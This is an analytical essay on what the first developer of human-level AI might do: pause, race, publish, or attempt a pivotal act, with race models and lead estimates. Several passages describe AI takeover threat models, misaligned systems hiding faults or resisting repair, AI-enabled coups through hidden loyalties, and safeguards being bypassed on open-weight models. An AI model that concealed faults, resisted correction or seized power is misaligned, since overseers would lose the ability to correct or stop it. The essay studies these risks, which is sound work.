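# Strategic options for the first developer of human-level AI

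## The choice facing the first developer

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are trying to build it, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are some months behind. The first company or state to succeed will for a time have a technology that nobody else has. It will have to decide whether to release the system, share it, hold it back or use it to build stronger AI.

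This decision differs from an ordinary product launch because a system that can do AI research can help produce more capable systems. Such automated AI research may eventually lead to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The period in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence is called takeoff, and it could take months or less (a fast takeoff) or years (a slow takeoff). In either case, a developer that starts a few months ahead could gain an overwhelming advantage or lose control of what it has built.

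People who run AI companies now expect to face this choice soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that the industry must slow down enough to get through the current period safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human involvement but may be able to soon, and that any company that let it do so would be acting dangerously.

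### When a developer is "first"

Definitions of human-level AI vary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers the common term artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he defines it as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, which is a stricter test than human level. Eli Lifland, who writes for the same group, uses two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" matches the top humans at AI research and can fully automate it, while a "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. A developer may reach the first milestone well before the second, and takeoff can begin at the first.

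Abilities also arrive unevenly, so a company can be first in one field and well behind in another. Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing low-level code for AI chips, which speeds up research experiments. But it trailed an OpenAI model that was seven months old on the hard mathematics problems of the FrontierMath benchmark.

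Secrecy also makes the date harder to determine. Kokotajlo guessed that developers typically announce a frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, for fear of a public backlash, a shutdown, or competitors racing harder. The only interval on record for a leading 2026 model is shorter. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview, or some version of it, from 24 February, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. But an ability first exists before staff get access to it, so this case does not refute his guess.

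Developers come to use AI to build AI gradually. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, describes a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data and speed up the arithmetic on chips, as they have at AI companies for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. So a developer may be first without knowing it, or may believe it is first while a rival has an equal system it hasn't disclosed. The first developer will probably have made several of the decisions below before anyone agrees that human-level AI exists.

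### The options

The choice has several parts, and a developer can set each of them separately, like a row of switches.

- It can train more capable systems or stop. A waiting period is a setting in between: a fixed time after training in which the developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with.
- It can use the system inside the company or leave it idle. This internal deployment ranges from office work to automated AI research, and it can go on whether or not outsiders have access.
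- It can give access to nobody, to a few or to all. Limited release means access for selected outside partners, with none for the general public. Public release means access for anyone through a product or interface, while the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.
- It can publish the weights, the methods behind them, both or neither. With open weights, anyone can run or alter the trained model and nobody can recall it.
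- It can merge its project with a rival's or go on competing.
- It can hand the system, or authority over it, to a government.

Real proposals combine several settings. By default, Kokotajlo expects a company to keep training, use its best system internally, release and publish nothing about it for months, and let in only a small part of the US government. He argues that the company should instead publish what its latest systems can do and its case for thinking them safe, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and keep the weights secure so that terrorists could not get them. This kind of "openness" does not require releasing the weights, a distinction he says he had earlier missed.

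Some changes of strategy are easy to reverse. A developer can withdraw access to a product in an afternoon, and it can end a pause whenever it likes. But it can't recall model weights once it has published them, so the risks that come with them remain. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust these were at release. A merger or a handover is also hard to undo, because the new partner has a say in the decision.

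The developer may not have sole control over whether its AI is trained and deployed. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial release, where the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Kokotajlo thinks that even a wholly selfish leadership would involve the White House, because a President who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who was already part of it would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

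### Three harms

The gravest possibility is takeover by a misaligned system. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. Control is the developers' ability to direct, correct and stop a system, even if its goals are in doubt. Kokotajlo argues for worrying about both by distinguishing two kinds of alignment failure. Engineers notice and fix most failures, but a few lead the system to hide the fault or resist repair. Once a system is broadly more capable than its makers and holds wide permissions, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few. His argument depends on development being hurried, as does much of the case for pauses.

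A few people could use AI to seize power even if it were not misaligned, because the system would do what its owners told it. Kokotajlo writes that a small group with an obedient superhuman system could have it help them take over the US government. He also describes milder temptations. Leaders who had made reckless decisions along the way might fear a trial if they gave up power, and might ask their AIs how to avoid one. He used to think the remedy was for good people to build such a system first, but he now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt good people too.

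Misuse by outsiders is the most familiar of the harms. Someone with access could use the system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Amodei holds that this depends on the safeguards a developer installs and how it tests them. Safeguards can be patchy. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws and stated no malicious purpose.

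An option that reduces one of these harms often adds to another. Secrecy keeps the system from criminals, but it leaves a few dozen people to judge whether the system is safe and a few more to decide what it is for. Open weights spread power more widely but also give criminals the system. Kokotajlo's compromise is meant to avoid this dilemma, and he estimates that it would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for misalignment. One reader replied under his essay that openness would not spread power, because power will belong to whoever chooses the system's goals, and a government that learns of the project can take over that choice. This is a serious objection where the seizure of power is concerned, but it doesn't answer the other argument for openness, that more people looking for a hidden fault are more likely to find it.

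### Four assumptions

People who agree about the harms still recommend opposite courses, mostly because they make different assumptions about four things.

The size of the first developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, measured in months of progress at a stated pace. A very large lead could amount to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate the world. A modest lead at least gives the developer extra time. Burning the lead means using some or all of it for safety work while rivals catch up.

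The speed of takeoff is how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. It determines how quickly a small lead can grow and how long people have to notice that something is wrong.

Quality of control is how reliably the developer can direct, correct and stop its system. Amodei and Lifland disagree most sharply about this. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland answers that this would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Nobody has a measurement that would settle how long the safety research will take, and the rest of their disagreement largely depends on the answer.

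Rivals and states may respond to the first developer by racing, slowing down in step, stealing the weights, regulating, negotiating or threatening. Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set a good example also induces others to race. If so, a leader that holds back slows its rivals as well as itself. Kokotajlo once worried that news of a breakthrough would spur competitors on, but he now thinks that they will go about as fast as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. If he is right, telling the public has little downside. Governments can also change the lead directly. Anthropic has urged tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to Chinese laboratories, and measures against distillation, the training of one model on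 the outputs of a stronger one.

### How large leads are now

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's November 2026 estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For a company considering a pause alone, the gap between American companies matters more, since its nearest competitor is probably American. If all the American companies slowed down together, the relevant gap would be their lead over Chinese models.

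Independent measurements of how far Chinese models trail American ones mostly fall in or near the same range. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each benchmark task a difficulty δ, with the chance that the model solves the task given by 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). It fits these numbers to the results, then looks up when the best American model had the same ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested about two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because it fixed its set of tests beforehand and included some that were not public. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall, but one from February in hacking skills. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since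 2023, with the gap always between four and 14 months.

Other measures show smaller gaps. MeriTalk, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reported that top American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the American one was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. However, a small difference in scores can hide a long gap in time when both models score near the top of a test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts Kimi K3's lag at about one and a half months on an index weighted towards everyday agent and coding tasks, and at four to five months on Epoch's broader index.

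These lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader that intends to stop needs to know how long its followers will take to reach its current level. That can be much longer than the lag if they progress more slowly than the leader did. If the mid-2026 trend holds, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but companies racing to build human-level AI would be competing with systems they had not yet released. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

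### What a lead is worth

The capability advantage from a lead of a few months depends on how fast AI is progressing, and that pace varies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of eight points on its index, or four months. It also put the frontier's average pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, at which eight points would take nearly seven months. The pace inside companies may be changing too. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

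Suppose a developer stops when it is six months ahead of its rivals, measured at the old pace of progress. The rivals will catch up in six months if they keep to that pace, or in two months if they move three times as fast. In general, a lead of L months allows a pause of L/r months, where r is the rivals' speed as a multiple of the old pace.

Suppose the developer has a six-month lead, keeps going, and uses its system for AI research, which triples its own pace while its rivals' pace stays the same. After six months, it has made 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace and its rivals have made six, so its lead has grown from six months to 18. More generally, if the leader moves at g times the old pace and its rivals at r times, a lead of L months becomes L + (g − r) × t after t months.

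| Leader's pace | Rivals' pace | What becomes of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Old pace | Gone after 6 months |
| Stopped | Three times the old pace | Gone after 2 months |
| Half the old pace | Old pace | Gone after 12 months |
| Three times the old pace, for 6 months | Old pace | Grows to 18 months |
| Three times the old pace, for 6 months | Three times the old pace | Still 6 months of old-pace progress, but buys a pause of only 2 |

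The fourth row is tempting for a developer that wants time for safety work, because racing first and pausing afterwards triples that time. But by the time it pauses, its systems have advanced by 18 months of progress at the old pace, and it has had only six calendar months to learn how to control them. The pause may also be shorter than planned. If rivals triple their pace too, the 18-month lead lasts six months, which is as long as the developer could have paused at the outset, while rivals were still slow.

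The calculations also depend on rivals having to do the work themselves. Anyone who steals the weights catches up immediately, however long the lead was. Amodei gave the security of the weights as one of the two main reasons Anthropic decided to delay training its next model.

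## Using the first system to stop every rival

A lead of a few months is short, and theft could end it even sooner. The most drastic response is for the first developer to use its system to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, whether by sabotage, by threats or by taking control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a first developer might gain enough power to do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the developer might have no other way to prevent a catastrophe.

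### From takeoff to world domination

Bostrom made his case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He often leaves readers to work out the conclusion themselves, as a critic complains in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, but his argument is roughly as follows.

1. At some point an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom calls this the crossover.
2. After the crossover, better systems make faster improvements, which produce still better systems. Further improvements also become easier to find, or at least not much harder.
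3. Takeoff therefore probably lasts somewhere between days and a few years, not decades.
4. Rival projects are often months or years apart, so the leader may finish takeoff before anyone else is far into it. It then has a decisive strategic advantage and can dominate the world.
5. The leader, or its AI, uses this advantage to suppress competitors and becomes the only power that matters.

Bostrom puts the second step as an equation. A system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it (optimisation power, O) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance, R):

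dI/dt = O / R

After the crossover, O grows along with I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If R is inversely proportional to I, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If R is proportional to I, growth is only linear.

Under exponential growth, a rival six months behind stays at the same fraction of the leader's ability throughout. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, that fraction shrinks towards zero, and a six-month lead becomes an overwhelming advantage. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, and nobody knows how hard it will be to improve a system already beyond human level.

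Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, wrote in *Superintelligence 6* that she did not think the argument for a fast takeoff held. She raised two difficulties in the comments on Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. The first was that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast. The second was that people who invest money get more money to invest, yet their wealth grows steadily rather than exploding. One reader answered that modern growth looks steady only to people living through it, and would look like an explosion to anyone from a premodern society.

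The fifth step is also open to doubt, because if people still control the system, they would have to choose domination. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to take over the world. Members of Grace's group disagreed about whether it could have. One suggested that a government facing even odds of supremacy or destruction would decline the gamble, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

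Bostrom calls the resulting order a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify. Such a machine might go almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background rules and otherwise leaving people alone.

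A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that persist because independent states don't trust each other to hold back. But if it went bad, no neighbour could overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom also warned that creating one by force would be costly and risky if opponents still had significant power. He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but this is a long-run forecast and not advice for a company to try to become one.

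### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. He argues that restraint by every major developer would only postpone the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Building a system that is safe because it is weak would not help either. He gives the example of a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later.

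Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the first developer needs its system to perform a "pivotal act", a single large task that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is using swarms of microscopic machines to burn all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems. He does not recommend doing this, but chose the example because it slightly overestimates how powerful the system would have to be.

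Yudkowsky argues that no weak act would be enough to stop every other project on Earth, because doing so takes a lot of power. If a safe, modest system could do it, he sees no reason why people would have to wait for AI. He overlooks tasks that are out of reach today only because they would take too many skilled workers, such as checking what every large data centre is computing. A human-level system could do that work, but it would still need the owners' permission.

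Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, proposes that the first system carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop later systems from destroying the world. The act would be large, but he wants the system behind it to be as limited as possible. He measures a plan's danger by the kind of thinking it requires of the AI, so a plan with alarming physical steps could be safer than a peaceful one if it needed less open-ended reasoning.

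Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, explains how such limits might help. A task-directed system follows a series of human orders, each of which takes a bounded amount of effort to complete. It can ask its users what they mean, and its developers can try to limit its abilities to what the task requires. The developers need to convey only what counts as doing that task safely, while a system pursuing long-term goals on its own would need a full account of human values. Even so, the entry describes this as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

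The limits apply more to the system's goals than to its abilities. Yudkowsky argues that a system that could hunt down the world's chips could do many other things, just as a program that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The system's developers would have to run something capable of killing everyone and rely on its design to prevent that, and the design would have to work on the first attempt.

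Some proposed pivotal acts are much less destructive. Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, suggested using AI to create detailed simulations of human brains and running thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers. The copies could follow AI projects around the world and intervene only where one became dangerous. Fifty researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would each have more than 800 years to work on alignment in one calendar month.

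Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, argued in the comments on the Arbital entry that a system which needed human orders for every important decision would be at an enormous disadvantage. He thought it would also be hardly safer than a system that predicted what the orders would be. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might learn to do a job with few side effects well before it could predict everything that people care about. If Christiano is right, a developer that limits its system for safety could lose the lead that the pivotal act depends on.

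### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that a careless developer could still cause human extinction after a careful one has succeeded. But he denies that the careful developer should therefore shut the others down by force, whether by hacking their computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, running propaganda campaigns against them or threatening them.

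He argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Employees who change jobs take news of the plan with them, and other companies learn that this one is prepared to attack their property. Those companies become frightened, race harder and take more risks. The company itself must hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and as it grows, those people will start to distrust one another too. Once the company has a powerful system, it will be under pressure to use it before competitors can stop it or prepare a defence.

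Critch also thinks humanity should have ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but that AI companies should not be the ones to plan them. A company will probably build AI with surprising abilities before it reaches human-level AI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. He originally called such regulation "legitimate", but after a reader complained that the word blurred several different objections, he asked instead for the consent of a broader group.

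A second essay by Critch, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes spreading the work among many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts. Each step would be small enough for others to see and contest, and no single company would have to set out to change the whole world.

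Yudkowsky replied that the proposal was too vague for anyone to judge whether it was less frightening than burning GPUs. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. This is a fair criticism of the example, which would need enormous surveillance and some force. But it does not answer Critch's point that a company that secretly plans to attack its competitors gives them a reason to race.

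In a reply under Critch's essay, Bensinger argues that a step can cause less harm itself but leave the world in more danger because of the delay it adds. He gives the example of American regulators who held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented any harm from the tests but let the virus do more. He expects careful AI projects to be slower than careless ones already, so extra steps could make them fail or cut corners. He would accept Critch's distributed process if it turned out to be the best option, but he opposes making pivotal acts a taboo subject, because people would then have to plan one in a hurry if it proved necessary. Another commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5%, and objected that the concept excludes gradual changes that add up.

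Much of this dispute depends on whether governments will act in time. One reader told Critch that supporters of pivotal acts were more pessimistic than he was about persuading institutions such as the United Nations, and were not committing the fallacy he claimed. Critch's approach looks more feasible now than it did in 2022, since Amodei is publicly asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous training. If companies already race as fast as they can, as Kokotajlo believes, frightening them does less harm than Critch supposed. This may not hold for states, because they can respond to a threat with more than extra research.

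### Can a short lead give dominance?

A pivotal act requires a large advantage over everyone who might resist, and in 2014 Christiano doubted that one project would have it. Grace's discussion gave the example of a team with a billion-dollar budget, which would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even then the team would produce a modest fraction of world output, and that after a thousandfold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought AI would be better suited to production than to war, and that a company that grew rich from it would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's.

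A larger project, with $100 billion, would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same output. Another member of the group objected that a project needn't outproduce the world, because it could steal resources or gain control of a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces. Christiano did allow that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, and expected that clearer communication and better decisions could make it much less likely.

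Christiano developed the case for slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and the mediocre one will already speed up the economy. He defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth at that pace would still be far faster than any in history. But many companies and states would have useful AI by the time the most powerful systems appeared, so none of them would face the leader unprepared.

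In a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo accepted this picture for the sake of argument and supposed that takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. A country with a 30-year lead in industrial technology could have beaten much larger opponents. At the higher speeds, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

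His range includes both answers for the leads of 2026. At 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, a four-month lead over another American company would equal a 33-year lead in that era. At ten times the speed, it would equal a little over three years, and even a 12-month lead over China would equal only ten. The historical comparison may also overstate the leader's advantage, because an AI system, unlike a steel industry, can be copied onto a hard drive.

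In the reading group, Kokotajlo defended another historical comparison, to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. Other members had objected that the Spanish relied on disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies. He answered that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. This weakens Christiano's comparison of total output, since a small power can win if it sets larger ones against each other. But the outcome would also depend on luck and politics, which are a poor basis for a plan that has to work the first time.

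States start with far more resources than companies, so a government with an army could make use of a smaller technological lead than a company could. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that democracies must therefore stay ahead of China.

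### Seizing power without accomplices

A developer that could overpower its rivals could probably overpower its own government too. In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, and enough refusals could stop them. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would remove this obstacle, because loyal systems could do the work of the people who might refuse.

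They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems they sell to the government, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on their owners. Or a few officials or executives could have sole access to superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power gradually until nobody could stop them.

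They recommend safeguards to keep any small group from having sole access to such systems. Companies should write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, including rules that the systems follow, have auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

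A unilateral pivotal act would be very hard to reconcile with these rules. It requires a small group with sole access to a superhuman system that will attack other people's property when told to. An AI trained to refuse unlawful seizures of power would probably also refuse to destroy the world's GPUs. If the company shared its system with independent parties, any of them could expose or obstruct the plan. A government could authorise the operation openly under its own law, but it would then hold an unchecked weapon, and other countries would have no say.

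Arbital concedes part of this problem, noting that a system that follows orders is a continuing temptation to whoever gives them, while one that acts on its own tempts people mainly during its development. Supporters of pivotal acts reply that the developers could end the immediate danger and then leave all lasting decisions to the rest of humanity. The developers might do that, but nobody else would be able to force them to.

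A human takeover may also make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with a lot of authority and can't easily ask other humans to monitor it. That would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The same applies to a company that attacks its rivals in secret, even if its motives are good.

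### When the option is defensible

Stopping rivals by force can still be the least bad choice if several conditions hold at once. Another developer would have to be on course to build a system that would kill or subjugate most people, with no government willing to prevent it in time. The leader would need a large enough advantage to stop every such project, and reliable control over the system it used to do so. Afterwards, it would have to keep that system even though the nearest government would have strong reasons to confiscate it and arrest the staff, and it would finally have to give up its power.

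Some of these assumptions are hard to reconcile. Alignment must be so hard that the rivals will fail at it, yet easy enough for the leader to have succeeded within its lead. Both could be true if the leader had discovered a method the others lacked. But then it could share the method, and would need force only against rivals that refused to use it.

A leader with a safe system may also have less drastic options. A reader of Critch's first essay suggested that the leader could make the world more resilient, for example by developing vaccines against engineered viruses, and could deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that harmed people. The same reader conceded that safety work takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the leader. A pivotal act would be the better choice only if attack were so much easier than defence that even a leader with a superior system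 couldn't protect people.

Yudkowsky does not think anyone is close to meeting the conditions. In *AGI Ruin* he said he would accept a system that could perform a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but that existing techniques were not on course to achieve even this. MIRI had acknowledged by then that its main research programme had largely failed, and since 2023 it has prioritised policy work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

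Kokotajlo, who had argued that a single project could come to dominate even in a slow takeoff, now also wants to slow everyone down. In July 2026 his AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks a delay could give the world time to prepare, though it doesn't expect to prevent superintelligence altogether.

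## Publishing the system or the methods behind it

A developer that does not want anyone, including itself, to have a monopoly on human-level AI could give up its lead by publishing the weights, so that anyone can run the system, or the methods, so that others can build their own. When Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, he said he thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, because then no small group could have far more power than everyone else.

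In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom concludes that nearly any kind of openness is good in the near term, but that publishing code and research could be dangerous once advanced AI is close.

### What a developer can open

Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean publishing source code and research findings as soon as practical. But a company can be open about some things and secretive about others, and his assessment depends on which ones it shares.

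| What the developer opens | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good at first, but may be harmful close to advanced AI because the race becomes tighter |
| Data | Much the same, with added privacy problems; many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques | Good, as long as they give away little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
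| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because trust grows and rivals have less to fear |

He has almost no reservations about sharing safety techniques, as long as they don't give away much else. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. For example, alignment researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which also made chatbots far more useful.

Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public time to prepare. It also shows a government when and where to step in if it wants to take over a project. Publishing the code makes a takeover harder, because it leaves less to seize and spreads the work across more countries.

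Bostrom does not discuss weights separately. Rivals who had the weights would already have a trained model, while rivals who had only the code would still need chips and data to train one. But the weights, unlike the code, don't show how to train the next model. This limit would matter less with human-level AI, since anyone who had the weights could have the system work on rediscovering the missing methods.

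### Why openness becomes riskier

In the short run, free code lets more people benefit from software, because copying it costs almost nothing. The effects over a few years are harder to predict. A law that forced every company to publish might reduce investment in research, because companies could no longer profit from exclusive ideas. A single company that chose to publish would probably speed up progress and might find hiring easier, because researchers like to build a reputation. Bostrom thought faster progress would do more good than harm at this stage.

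As advanced AI gets close, he worries less about the speed of progress than about how tight the race becomes. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them stay near the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its system works. With an eight-month lead, it can finish this work and still be first. If publishing its methods has cut that lead to two months, it must either skip most of the work or let someone else go ahead. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will skip the work.

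A tight race also penalises safety measures that make a system less effective. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could use the slow version while looking for a better one, but a developer with a small lead would fall behind if it did the same.

Openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI. But Bostrom thinks it also makes a singleton less likely, which he counts as a possible disadvantage. If an engineered microbe became cheap to make and very expensive to defend against, someone would probably release one in a world with many independent powers. He also doesn't expect many AI systems to keep one another in check. Developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, and competition among modern humans did not protect the other hominid species.

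If chips are scarce, publishing the methods benefits whoever owns the chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A company that published its methods now would therefore mostly strengthen other companies with large American data centres.

Publishing helps small groups compete when progress depends on ideas that few researchers would have. Bostrom illustrates this with a toy model in which building advanced AI requires k key ideas, each unlikely to occur to any one researcher. If groups keep their ideas secret, a group ten times larger than another is about ten times as likely to have each idea, and therefore about 10^k times as likely to have them all, or 1,000 times if k is three. But if everyone publishes until only one idea is missing, the larger group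 is only about ten times as likely to find it.

A company could try to get the benefits without the danger by publishing early and stopping before the critical period. But Bostrom points out that if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness is no guarantee that it will share advanced AI. In 2017, for example, he described openness as part of OpenAI's brand, but the company now keeps the weights of its best models private.

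His verdict also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could benefit greatly if AI arrived sooner and extended their lives. Most of them would also do better with a guaranteed small share of an enormous fortune than with a small chance of all of it, which favours spreading power widely. The case against openness is stronger if future generations count too, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

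### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple model to show why a narrow lead leaves little room for safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
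- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, or enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

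s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If e rises to 1, the leader must cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

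| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A leader that publishes its methods reduces its lead, D. In this model, that makes a disaster more likely unless enmity falls by at least the same proportion. Bostrom thinks enmity could fall, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to hurry. But the lead shrinks at once, while rivals may take years to trust the leader.

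Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. For two teams with e = 1, whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster under their formulas is zero if neither team knows even its own capability. It is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. With five teams that all know one another's capabilities, it is 67%.

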